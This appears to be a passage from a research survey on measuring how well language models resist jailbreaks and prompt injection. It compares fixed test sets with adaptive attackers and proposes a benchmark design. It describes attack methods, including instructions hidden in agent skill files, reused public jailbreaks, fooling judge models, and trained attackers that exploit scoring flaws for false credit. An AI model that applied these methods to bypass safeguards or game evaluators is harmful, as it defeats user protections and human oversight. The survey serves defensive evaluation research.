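With the first set of instructions, giving the target a memory lowered the attacker's success by 26 points. This fits the earlier point that a failed attempt can count against the attacker if the target still sees it. But nearly all of the drop came from the scenario in which the target extracts action items from meeting notes, where the attacker's wins fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18. Wins fell from 13 to 11 in the password scenario and stayed at 5 in the paper-review scenario.

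With the second set of instructions, memory made the target easier to beat. Changing the instructions also had a larger effect than adding memory, cutting the attacker's success rate against a target without memory from 57.4% to 3.7%. An evaluator who compared separate sessions with one long conversation, and rewrote the attacker's instructions to fit the new setup, could therefore mistake the effect of the instructions for an effect of the conversation.

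### Replaying the winning attacks

Jain and colleagues also took the inputs from 62 winning contests, including the failed attempts before each win, and replayed each sequence unchanged three times against each target. The sequences worked in 125 of 186 trials (67.2%) on the original target but in only 44 of 372 (11.8%) on the other two.

Feedback therefore seems to matter more for finding an attack than for reusing it on the same target, as with the replayed conversations described earlier. The failures in the other third of trials suggest that some of the original successes were partly luck. *The Great Pretender* (2026) addresses the same instability in jailbreaks with a measure that counts an attack as successful only if every repeat works.

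Transfer between targets was very uneven. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

General strategies may transfer better than exact inputs. *SIR* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, used feedback from attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 to develop new strategies, then kept them fixed. Giving an attacker either of two of these strategies raised its success against two other models, one from another company, without further feedback. A fixed attacker can therefore benefit from feedback that someone else gathered on a different target.

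### Other experiments that remove feedback

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, separated the parts of the history that Security Arena's control removed together. They trained an attacker to plant up to three injections during a single run of an agent, then tested it on 1,187 cases while hiding different information:

| What the attacker could see | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Everything | 38.8% |
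| Everything except how the agent had responded | 36.8% |
| History from other tasks instead of its own | 36.0% |
| Everything except its own earlier injections | 35.8% |
| No history and no record of the agent's work | 29.6% |

Removing all feedback lowered success by 9.2 percentage points. Each of the smaller changes lowered it by two or three points, which could be chance in a single run. The parts of the history may also overlap, so an attacker missing one can rely on the others.

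Fixed templates succeeded in only 13.1% of cases against the same agent. If the cases were equally difficult, the trained attacker's advantage over the templates would be about 26 points, and 16 of those would remain without any feedback. The cases differed, so this split is only a rough guide. The attacker was also trained with feedback, so removing it may have hurt this attacker more than it would hurt one trained without it.

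Two experiments on jailbreaks found larger effects. *TrailBlazer* (Yoon, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to choose how to change a prompt, with up to 50 queries per request. Success rose from 37.2% to 65.4% when the attacker could also see one previous step, including features of the reply and its score. *An Optimizable Suffix Is Worth A Thousand Templates* (2024) hid the attacker's earlier suffixes and their scores, which cut success against Llama 2 from 75% to 35%. Both experiments changed access to scores and other history together, so they can't show how much the target's words helped.

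*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* found that an adaptive attacker did no better than repeating the first turn. The team then showed the attacker three random successful and failed attacks from other runs, after which it did better than the repeats by a negligible margin.

The attacker's prior knowledge may explain some of these differences. In Security Arena, the attackers were general-purpose models whose first attempts almost always failed, so they had a lot to learn from the replies. Zhang and colleagues' attacker had already trained on similar tasks and had only three chances to use what it learned. In the Gemini study, the attacker got verdicts on its earlier attempts, but the verdicts may not reveal what to change.

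Another way to test the value of feedback is to corrupt it. *D-Judge* (2026) describes a defence that rewords the target's replies without changing their meaning, so that the attacker's judge misreads the attack's progress. The success rate of X-Teaming, a live multi-turn attack described earlier, fell from 72.2% to 17.0%, even though the judge had been told that replies might be reworded. Some of this drop came from attacks that stopped early because they were wrongly judged successful. When the attacker had to keep going, success fell from 73.0% to 30.8%. This is strong evidence that X-Teaming relies on its feedback, but misleading feedback can be worse than none, so the 42-point drop may exaggerate how much accurate feedback adds.

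### Comparisons without these controls

The best-known gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks come from studies that lack a no-feedback control. Nasr and colleagues didn't give their attacker model the same 800 attempts without feedback, so we can't tell how much of their 72-point difference came from extra attempts, better wording or feedback. The smaller gap that He and colleagues found has the same problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* points out that PAIR's original evaluation didn't compare the attack with repeats of its first prompt either.

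CAISI reported one of the largest increases. American and British government testers wrote new attacks specifically for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The testers used separate tasks to develop and test their attacks, so they hadn't simply tailored them to the test tasks. But they were skilled writers who could try many ideas and keep the best. A control for this would need equally skilled testers to write the same number of attacks without seeing how the model responded.

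Even without a control, researchers can report how many successes came before any feedback, as Franco did for tree search. In *ADVERSA*, which covers only 15 conversations, three of the four jailbreaks came in the first round, and the fourth came after the attacker changed its approach.

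## When does a fixed test set give the right answer?

A fixed test gives about the same answer as an adaptive one when it includes an attack nearly as effective as the best one an adaptive adversary would find. This was true of several experiments described earlier. On Fable 5.1, Franco found that one-shot persuasion did almost as well as tree search. In the Gemini monitor study, repeating the first turn did as well as adapting. On AdvBench, an attacker that had trained on similar requests and planned all its turns in advance beat a live one against three of four targets.

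A well-designed script can succeed most of the time even against frontier models. *For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) reports that an attack it classifies as static succeeded 80.7% of the time on average against GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, an improvement of more than 40% over leading existing attacks.

### Choosing among six templates

*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) studies logs of attacks on agents built on five models. Each attack hides a harmful instruction in a skill file, which an agent loads to learn how to do a task. The instruction comes in six wordings, or templates. The paper compares an attacker that always used the same template with two that chose templates based on results. These two chose using half of the runs and were scored on the other half, across 200 random splits.

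| Attacker | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Fixed template for all models | 70.27% |
| One template for all models, chosen from results | 70.18% |
| One template per model, chosen from results | 80.62% |

Choosing one template for all the models gained nothing, because the fixed template was already the most successful in the collection.

The attacker that knew which model it faced seemed to gain 10.35 percentage points, mostly against GPT-5.4 mini, where success rose from 53.9% to 95.7%. However, the logs don't cover every template under the same conditions, so differences in conditions may explain some of the gain. When Bhatti and Vaddina compared only runs with matching run numbers and sandbox settings, the gain fell to 1.31 points (95% interval −3.59 to 8.24), so the true gain could be zero or as much as eight points.

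Choosing among six templates is a weak form of adaptation. The attacker can't write new text, combine two templates or revise one after a refusal. It can do no better on any model than the best of the six, which a fixed test could find by running all six on each model. In practice, the attacker picked only from the three templates that had been run on all five models. The result is therefore weak evidence about attackers that write their own text.

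Even this weak attacker reduced how often GPT-5.4 flagged the hidden instruction. After matching for run configuration, the model flagged it in 22.6% of runs with the fixed template, but only 3.0% with the template chosen for that model. A fixed test could therefore get the success rate roughly right and still greatly overstate how often a model notices an attack, which matters for any defence that relies on the model noticing.

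### A broad fixed test of four models

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, built a much larger fixed test. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. They include 23 ways to present a harmful request, 21 additions such as a persona or a false claim of authority, 17 transformations such as encodings, and 6 scripted follow-up messages. These techniques can be combined into more than 100 million different attacks. The team ran 1,500 of them, 1,000 assembled at random and 500 by an experienced tester. None of the attacks changes in response to the target.

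The test has 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of the goals in a domain. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight goals per domain and continued only if it worked on at least four. The team then tried the remaining attacks on another 24 goals, and tried those that worked on at least half of these on all 72.

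| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs assume an attacker with FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating real prices. They differ by a factor of more than 200, and the test clearly separates the two weaker models from the two stronger ones.

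The expert's attacks worked more often than the random ones but mostly exposed the same weak points. Across the ten combinations of a domain and a model (Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro), the two sets' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. This suggests that the order doesn't depend much on who assembles the attacks. But the expert also wrote every attack in advance, so the correlation doesn't show that an adaptive attacker would find the same order.

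The test can't rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol because both scored zero. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, but they note that these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress.

A score of zero also doesn't rule out many undiscovered jailbreaks. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health". If none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, the true share could still be as high as about 0.3%. In a space of 100 million attacks, that would be 300,000 universal jailbreaks, and an attacker who learns from replies wouldn't have to search for them at random. Franco's tree search got harmful replies from Fable 5 on 5.02% of requests, although a single harmful reply is much easier to get than a universal jailbreak.

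### An old jailbreak on a new model

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) used an even simpler fixed test on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The researchers then tried a jailbreak that someone had shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It took about 15 minutes of effort and worked unchanged on 100% of the requests, so feedback couldn't have raised the success rate.

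Old attacks don't usually transfer this well. In Security Arena, frozen attacks worked on other targets in only 11.8% of trials. The jailbreak probably worked here because DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a direct successor to the model it was written for, and the developer hadn't fixed the weakness.

On the MLCommons benchmark, by contrast, Maple and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a smaller share of unsafe replies under attack than to plain requests. The two tests used different requests and judges, but averaging may also explain part of the difference. The MLCommons figure combines eleven attacks. If one of them always worked and the other ten never did, 9.1% of replies would be unsafe, which is less than the 11.08% average for plain requests across the benchmark's models. A model could therefore appear to resist jailbreaks even if an attacker who used the right one would succeed every time.

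### What a success proves and what a failure proves

These cases suggest that a successful attack in a fixed test set proves a weakness, because an adaptive adversary can send the same attack. If every attack in the set fails, we know only that those attacks failed. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, for example, the defences that did best against fixed templates had attack success rates of up to 50.0% under adaptive attack.

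The first half of the rule depends on the judge's accuracy. In a check against 600 human labels, FAR.AI's automated judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the replies that weren't jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak must succeed on at least 54 of 72 goals, so judging errors alone are very unlikely to produce one.

The MLCommons judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe replies in its calibration set. Its error rate on safe replies must have been lower on the benchmark itself, because otherwise it would have counted at least 37.9% of all replies under attack as unsafe, and it counted only 18.65%. But nobody knows how much lower, so a single unsafe verdict from this benchmark is weak evidence that the tested model is vulnerable.

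The second half of the rule also has exceptions. When every attack in a fixed set fails, the result is more informative if the attacks are varied and the developer hasn't seen them. About 6% of FAR.AI's random attacks were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5. All 1,000 failed against Fable 5, which would have been practically impossible if it were equally weak. The test therefore shows that Fable 5 is much more robust than Grok 4.5 against this kind of attack, though it can't show that Fable 5 is safe.

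### What fixed sets are good for

Fixed test sets work well as regression tests, which check whether a new version of a system still has an old problem or has gained a new one. If DeepSeek's developers had run the public V3.2 jailbreak on V4-Pro before release, they would have found the weakness in minutes. FAR.AI similarly used its attacks to compare Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.3. The number of expert attacks that were universal in biology fell from ten to zero, but in the other four domains it stayed about the same or rose. Both versions faced the same attacks, so a luckier search for attacks can't explain the change.

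Fixed sets are also useful for comparing models or defences. This works best when the attacks are varied and the differences are large. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* gives an example where it failed. It compares spotlighting with a self-reminder, a prompt that reminds the model to behave responsibly, on 300 requests to Llama 3.1 8B:

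| Defence | Fixed attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 7.0% | 31.3% |

The results on the fixed test set are too close to separate the two defences, so a developer might choose spotlighting, which turned out to be almost twice as easy to beat. The paper suggests that an attacker with several attempts can get the model to stop treating the marked text only as data.

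A fixed test is also cheaper. It needs no attacker model while it runs, and the evaluator can send all the prompts at once. The first stage of FAR.AI's test used 60,000 attack prompts per model, while trying every attack on every goal would have taken 540,000. Timm and colleagues considered a separate adaptive search for each attack too expensive at this scale.

Finally, other researchers can repeat a fixed test exactly, or score the saved replies again with a better judge. The replies may still vary between runs, and results are comparable only while the test stays the same. The average resilience gap in the MLCommons benchmark fell from 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0. But the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed, so the drop doesn't show that models became safer.

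### How a test set ages

A public test set loses value once developers train on it, because a model can learn to refuse those particular prompts without becoming more robust to others. Developers also block widely circulated jailbreaks, so Timm and colleagues wrote their own versions of published techniques instead of copying the original prompts.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared how ten guard models, which screen requests for a chatbot, performed on public and newly written prompts. The best model overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects that the public prompts were in its training data, but the study doesn't show this directly. There were only 145 new prompts, and many used business or research framings that may have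 been harder to recognise. Still, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points on the same prompts.

Maple and colleagues warn that developers may train a model to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless. Such a model could do better under attack than on plain requests, as three of the eight models in the MLCommons test did. But those three may instead have failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge may have failed to understand their replies. Sending harmless requests in the same disguises would help separate these explanations.

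A fixed test set stays useful for longer if its details are kept secret. MLCommons doesn't publish its attack prompts or say which attacks it uses. It also keeps the judge's component models secret so that developers can't tune their systems to satisfy the judge. The drawback is that only authorised reviewers can check the details.

FAR.AI left details of successful jailbreaks out of its public report but gave AI companies the full version before publication so they could improve their safeguards. This should make the models safer, but it will also make a good score on the same 1,500 attacks less informative next time. FAR.AI can draw new attacks from the same 100 million combinations, although developers can also train on the 67 underlying techniques.

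An attack's age weakens the evidence from its failure much more than the evidence from its success. A model may resist an old public jailbreak only because it was trained on it, but if the jailbreak works, the model has a real weakness that anyone who finds the prompt can exploit.

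## How can an adaptive test mislead?

An adaptive test can make a target look more or less vulnerable than it is, even though it doesn't depend on old prompts. An attacker that keeps searching will also find replies that the judge wrongly counts as successful attacks, and a weak attacker may fail against a target that a stronger one would break.

### How a safe target can appear to fail 39% of the time

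Suppose a target refuses every harmful request, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies as jailbreaks. With one attempt per request, the measured attack success rate (ASR) would be about 1%. With 50 attempts per request and independent errors, it would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The judge that Chao and colleagues chose for PAIR wrongly flagged 7% of replies that weren't jailbreaks, which would give a measured ASR of about 97% under the same conditions.

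Repetition alone causes this problem, so a fixed test with 50 prompts per request would have it too. An adaptive attacker can make it worse by steering towards the judge's mistakes. Suppose a tenth of the target's replies are harmless crime fiction, and the judge wrongly flags 10% of those and makes no other errors. The average error rate is still 1%. But an attacker that has learned from earlier requests to ask only for fiction would appear to succeed on 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, of the requests.

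Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, checked how often this kind of error occurs. They ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, and had people label 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people rated 5,205 of them (78%) harmless. (The paper describes the 78% as the harmful share, but it also reports that the most harmless rating was the most common.) The labelling rules favoured the attacker, because a reply counted as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work.

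Four other judges scored only slightly above chance on a balanced sample of these replies. Every reply in the sample had already convinced one judge, so this result doesn't show how accurate the four are in general. The inflation was especially large for best-of-N, which made up to 10,000 attempts per request.

One remedy is to correct the success rate for the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people confirm. If the precision is p and a request has K flagged replies, the request counts as 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ of a success instead of 1. For the target that never fails, p is zero, so the corrected rate is zero. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) applies this correction to an attack optimised against a judge. The attack's success rate fell, but the attack still clearly beat the method it was built on, so not all of its improvement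 came from fooling the judge.

The correction works least well when an attacker has found a blind spot in the judge. If the judge's precision is 20%, the correction counts a request with 20 flagged replies as 99% of a success. But if the judge made the same mistake on 20 nearly identical replies, the correct figure is zero.

Checking flagged replies afterwards can also make the final rate too low, because a search that stopped at a false success might have found a real jailbreak if it had continued.

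The judge that guides a search may matter less than the one that scores the results. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran PAIR with two attackers and varied the judge that gave them feedback. A separate judge then scored all 25 prompts for each request. Changing the guiding judge hardly affected the share of requests with at least one success. A better guiding judge only helped to pick the most promising prompt.

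### Attackers trained on a faulty score

Training an attacker on a score gives it more opportunity to exploit the score's flaws. Nasr and colleagues saw this with StruQ, one of the twelve defences they attacked. The attacker had to make the model output a particular phrase, and its score depended on how probable that phrase was. It learned to repeat a string many times, which made the model likely to echo it. This earned a high score but revealed little about the defence. Nasr and colleagues warn that models used as judges can be exploited in the same way, and they checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none relied on a flaw in the scoring.

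*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) looks for false successes in a system that trains an attacker against the guardrails of financial-services models. In each of 50 rounds, the attacker writes twelve attacks for each of four goals. A scorer rates how well the target kept to its policy from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.25 counts as a break. Training then favours the attacks that did better than others with the same goal.

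An attacker can get undeserved credit in this system in two ways:

- **Missing data.** In one task, the attacker has to disguise a given piece of personal data, such as a phone number, so that a detector overlooks it. If the attacker leaves the number out or changes a digit, the detector's silence looks like a successful evasion.
- **The wrong failure.** The judge may credit a failure that has nothing to do with the goal. In an invented example, the goal is to get a cake recipe, and the target instead gives out someone's email address and phone number. This is a privacy failure, but the attacker hasn't achieved its goal.

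The system already withheld credit if it couldn't find the exact data in the attack, but an exact search can also reject legitimate disguises, such as unusual characters. Liu and colleagues therefore tested other checks on 800 attacker-written cases. Jev, a model specialised in making decisions, wrongly found the data in 2.5% of the cases where it was absent and missed it in 3.0% of those where it was present. An earlier check that used a language model had corresponding error rates of 13.5% and 11.0%.

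To study the other problem, they picked 274 breaks that the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had credited but whose explanations suggested a mismatch with the goal. One researcher reviewed them by hand and found that the attacker had not achieved its goal in any of them. Because the team chose these cases for their suspicious explanations, the sample doesn't show how common the error is.

Jev rejected 223 of the 274 false breaks (81.4%). It also rejected about a third of the breaks that Opus had credited in a larger set of logged conversations. Jev may therefore be too strict, but some of those breaks may also have been false. A second model, Laya, agreed with Opus 92.3% of the time after training on Opus's verdicts, but this kind of training can also pass on Opus's mistakes.

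Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their study shows the scoring rewarded false successes, but not that the attacker learned to seek them out. They haven't trained an attacker with the improved checks, so nobody knows how much the checks would change what it learns.

### When the attacker is too weak

A low success rate may reflect a weak attacker. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind with 100 prompt-injection scenarios in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). Sixteen copies of an attacker model shared notes as they searched for text that would make an agent call a tool unrelated to its task. In one scenario, they had to make an agent that was booking a tutoring session record someone's blood pressure. A program, rather than a judge model, checked whether the tool call matched the attacker's goal.

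These are the shares of scenarios in which each attacker succeeded:

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash as attacker, 150 queries | Gemini 3.8 Flash as attacker, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon as attacker, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon as attacker, up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 30% | 69% | 94% |
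| Kimi K3 | 91% | 93% | 95% | 99% |

An evaluator with only the Flash models as attackers would have found no weakness in Gemini 4 Argon. Argon failed a third of the scenarios when the attacker was another instance of Argon with the full budget. The ranking of the targets was fairly stable, but the gaps between them varied with the attacker. Kimi K3 looked nearly four times as vulnerable as Gemini 3.8 Flash against the weakest attacker and only slightly more vulnerable against the strongest.

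These rates may be higher than those for products in use. Kurakin and colleagues turned off the defences that Google adds around its Gemini models. The unrelated tool calls were also harmless, so a target's tendency to refuse harmful actions couldn't protect it.

Panfilov and colleagues measured the effect of capability more broadly, using four jailbreak methods on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They scored each model's general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. If a is the attacker's score and t the target's, both as fractions, the capability gap is

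gap = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t)).

The success rate s follows an S-shaped curve. For the median target, it is roughly

ln(s / (1 − s)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

By this formula, an attacker that matches its target succeeds on about 31% of requests. An attacker that scores 50% against a target that scores 80% succeeds on about 4%, and with the scores reversed, it succeeds on about 83%. An evaluator who kept the same attacker while targets improved would therefore see success rates fall even if the targets' safety training stayed the same.

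General ability doesn't fully explain attack success, though. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than expected from their scores, probably because of their safety training. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, when each model attacked itself, so that attacker and target were equally capable, Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 83% of scenarios and Gemini 4 Argon in 13%. The formula may also underestimate attackers specially trained in jailbreaking.

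A target can also look safe because the attacker model refuses to attack it. To prevent this, Panfilov and colleagues trained all 22 attacker models on about 1,500 harmful examples.

A capable attacker may still use the wrong method. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 published attacks on GPT-5.1 with the same software and judge. Success rates ranged from 0% to 94% and averaged 29.5%. Six attacks scored 0%, including Tree of Attacks with Pruning, the adaptive search that found the most jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 in Franco's study. Results also depend on an attack's settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that PAIR's best configuration failed on some requests that succeeded with other PAIR configurations.

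Finally, the judge may miss a successful attack. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports that changing how a reply was wrapped, but not its content, could fool every general-purpose language model it tested as a judge. A dedicated classifier resisted these changes but failed against an attack that used its internals.

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) describes an extreme case in which a defence filters its replies with the evaluator's own judge. This defence would get a perfect score by definition, because it would block every reply the judge might flag, but any harmful reply the judge misses would still reach the user.

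### When can two success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison meaningful. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare. To check this, evaluators have to specify what counts as a success, which harmful goals their requests represent, and what the attacker can know, do and spend.

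A medical trial that compared three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another would fail this condition. The jailbreak comparison mentioned earlier also failed it. One method had a success rate of 89% with 392 attempts per request, and the other had a success rate of 31% with one attempt.

The other condition is measurement validity, which means that the test measures what it is supposed to. For example, the requests have to be harmful. One published set of "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found only one clear violation among the set's ten prompts that supposedly violated OpenAI's rules on political activities.

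The judge also has to be about equally accurate for both targets. If α is the true success rate of single attempts, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = (share of real successes flagged) × α + (share of harmless replies flagged) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two targets both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured failure rates still differ, at 46% and 60%, because the judge flags 76% of the harmful replies and 16% of the harmless ones from the first target, but 90% and 30% from the second. They therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack method.

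Adaptive tests make these conditions harder to meet because they have more settings that can differ, such as the stopping rule. Suppose half of the requests always succeed, the other half never do, and the budget is ten attempts per request. If the attacker uses every attempt, 50% of attempts succeed. If it stops at the first success, each easy request takes one attempt and each hard one takes ten, so one attempt in eleven succeeds, or about 9%. The success rate per request is 50% either way.

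An attacker's success rate can also depend on whether the test lets it reuse strategies from earlier scenarios. Kurakin and colleagues' strongest attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65% of scenarios when it started without any stored strategies, and in 95% when it could save the strategies that worked and reuse them in later scenarios.

The target's safeguards have to match as well. *ATTCK-R* (2026) reports that the GALA attack's average success rate fell from 89.6% to 60.8% when the targets had a safety prompt.

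A hosted model may change between tests even if its name stays the same. Rando and colleagues point out that companies update hosted models unannounced, often to block attacks that researchers have just reported. If an adaptive attacker does worse a month later, the company may have fixed a weakness or the search may have been unlucky. Schwinn and colleagues left hosted models out of their study partly because of such updates. They also found that submitting harmful requests often got accounts suspended, which can cut a test short and bias its results.

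### Does one real break settle the question?

People who favour adaptive testing have a good answer to the problem of false successes. Security is about the worst case, so one real break shows that a defence can fail, and a person can check whether the break is real. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should be judged against the strongest possible attacker, one who knows its design and has no artificial limit on computing power. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of work from their criticism, because an example of a failure is useful even if nobody calculates a rate from it. Rando and colleagues agree that it is worth showing that a model can be manipulated into producing harmful content, even if nobody can say exactly how harmful it is.

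Checking by hand has limits too. Rando and colleagues note that non-experts struggle to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Checking whether an agent sent an email is easier, but Nasr and colleagues found that even AgentDojo's automatic checks were sometimes wrong, and human judges had to settle participants' appeals.

The worst-case argument is also little help in interpreting a test that finds no break. Nasr and colleagues accept that no experiment can prove a defence robust. Evaluators can only try to break it and fail, and how much we learn from that failure depends on how hard they tried.

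The argument also doesn't help a developer choose between two defences that both eventually fail. If one takes ten queries to break and the other takes ten thousand, the second will stop more real attackers. Nasr and colleagues reply that a defence isn't truly secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can beat it in a day. That is a reasonable standard for protection against a determined attacker, but most attackers have less time and money. Rando and colleagues distinguish average-case progress from worst-case security. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack than older ones, but say that most models still produce harmful content under attack.

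## How should a benchmark combine fixed and adaptive tests?

A benchmark can run both kinds of test on the same cases, with the same judge and the same number of attempts, and report the results separately. The fixed test gives a score that evaluators can compare across models and over time, and the adaptive test finds failures that a fixed set misses. To learn why the adaptive test finds more, the benchmark needs an attacker that gets the same number of attempts but doesn't see the model's replies.

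### The design in order

1. Describe the adversary: its goal, what it can see and change, what it knows about the defence, and how many attempts it gets.
2. Decide whether each attempt opens a fresh session or continues the last one.
3. Choose the judge and check it on harmless cases before any attack begins.
4. Run the fixed and adaptive tests as matched arms (groups of runs that differ in only one respect).
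5. Publish the success rate after each number of attempts.
6. Save the attacks that worked, with the target and the date, and replay them on later models.

Suppose the target is a customer-service agent that reads email, and the attacker wants it to forward a customer's file to an outside address. The attacker can send 20 emails and see the agent's answers, but not its instructions. They know that a filter screens incoming mail, but not which one. Each attempt should start a fresh session if the agent handles each email separately, or continue the same session if it keeps the whole thread. This choice matters because in Security Arena, the 15-round benchmark described earlier, giving the target a memory changed the attacker's success rate considerably.

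The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recommends a similar starting point in *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025), which advises developers to state what their safeguards must prevent, which threat actors they have in mind and what they are assuming. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue that testers should prioritize clear product safety specifications and what real attackers might do. Evaluators can draw a shared vocabulary from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft taxonomy that classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

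A judge's false alarms add up over repeated attempts. Even if the judge wrongly flags only one in 1,000 harmless replies, about 2% of cases would show a false success within 20 attempts. Confirming an error rate that low would take about 3,000 harmless replies with no false alarms, so it is often less work to have people check every flagged success.

### Four arms that separate the causes

Suppose the benchmark has 200 harmful requests and allows 20 attempts at each, all in fresh sessions. The four arms are:

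- **Fixed set, once.** The target gets one prewritten prompt for each request.
- **Fixed set, repeated.** The target gets the same prompt 20 times.
- **Attacker without feedback.** An attacker model writes 20 prompts for each request. It sees its own earlier prompts but no replies or scores.
- **Attacker with feedback.** The same model, with the same instructions, also sees the replies and scores.

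Showing the attacker without feedback its own earlier prompts helps it avoid repeating itself. Jain and colleagues hid these prompts in their control. Evaluators should also tell both attackers at the start that they have 20 attempts.

The numbers in this table are invented. They give the share of requests with at least one success so far:

| Attempts | Fixed set | Attacker without feedback | Attacker with feedback |
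|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 11% | 21% | 25% |
| 10 | 13% | 27% | 35% |
| 20 | 15% | 31% | 42% |

The fixed set's first attempt also serves as the "fixed set, once" arm, so the evaluator has to run only three of the four.

A study that compared one fixed attempt with the full adaptive attack would report a difference of 36 percentage points, from 6% to 42%. The arms divide it as follows:

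| Cause | Comparison | Difference (percentage points) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying | 6% to 15% | 9 | 25% |
| Wording | 15% to 31% | 16 | 44% |
| Feedback | 31% to 42% | 11 | 31% |

Only the last 11 points are an adaptivity gap.

How much of the gain is attributed to retrying and how much to the attacker's wording depends on which is added first. If wording comes first, it adds only 4 points with one attempt (from 6% to 10%), and retrying with new prompts then adds 21 (from 10% to 31%). Extra attempts help more when each one is different, so neither order gives a more correct split. The estimate for feedback is 11 points in both cases.

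The two attackers should do about equally well on the first attempt, since neither has seen a reply. A large difference there would suggest chance or a mistake in the set-up. The attacker with feedback was still improving in the last rows, so 42% is not the most it could achieve.

The fixed arm should use the best prompts available. If the evaluator has 20 prewritten prompts for each request, sending all of them shows what a fixed set can do better than sending one prompt 20 times. Another optional arm could give the attacker a description of the defence, which would separately measure how much that knowledge helps.

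### How many cases?

To distinguish two success rates p₁ and p₂, each arm needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size with a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Success rates to tell apart | Cases per arm |
|---|---|
| 5% and 25% | about 50 |
| 5% and 15% | about 140 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 40% and 50% | about 390 |

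In the invented example, an evaluator would need about 300 requests per arm to reliably detect the 11-point effect of feedback. With 200, the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 20 points, so the evaluator could say that feedback probably helped but not by how much. Using the same requests in every arm usually narrows the interval, because the comparison then depends only on the requests where one attacker succeeded and the other didn't.

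Each request counts as one case here, regardless of the number of attempts, because attempts at the same request tend to succeed or fail together. Sending 20 prompts for each of 200 requests therefore gives 200 cases.

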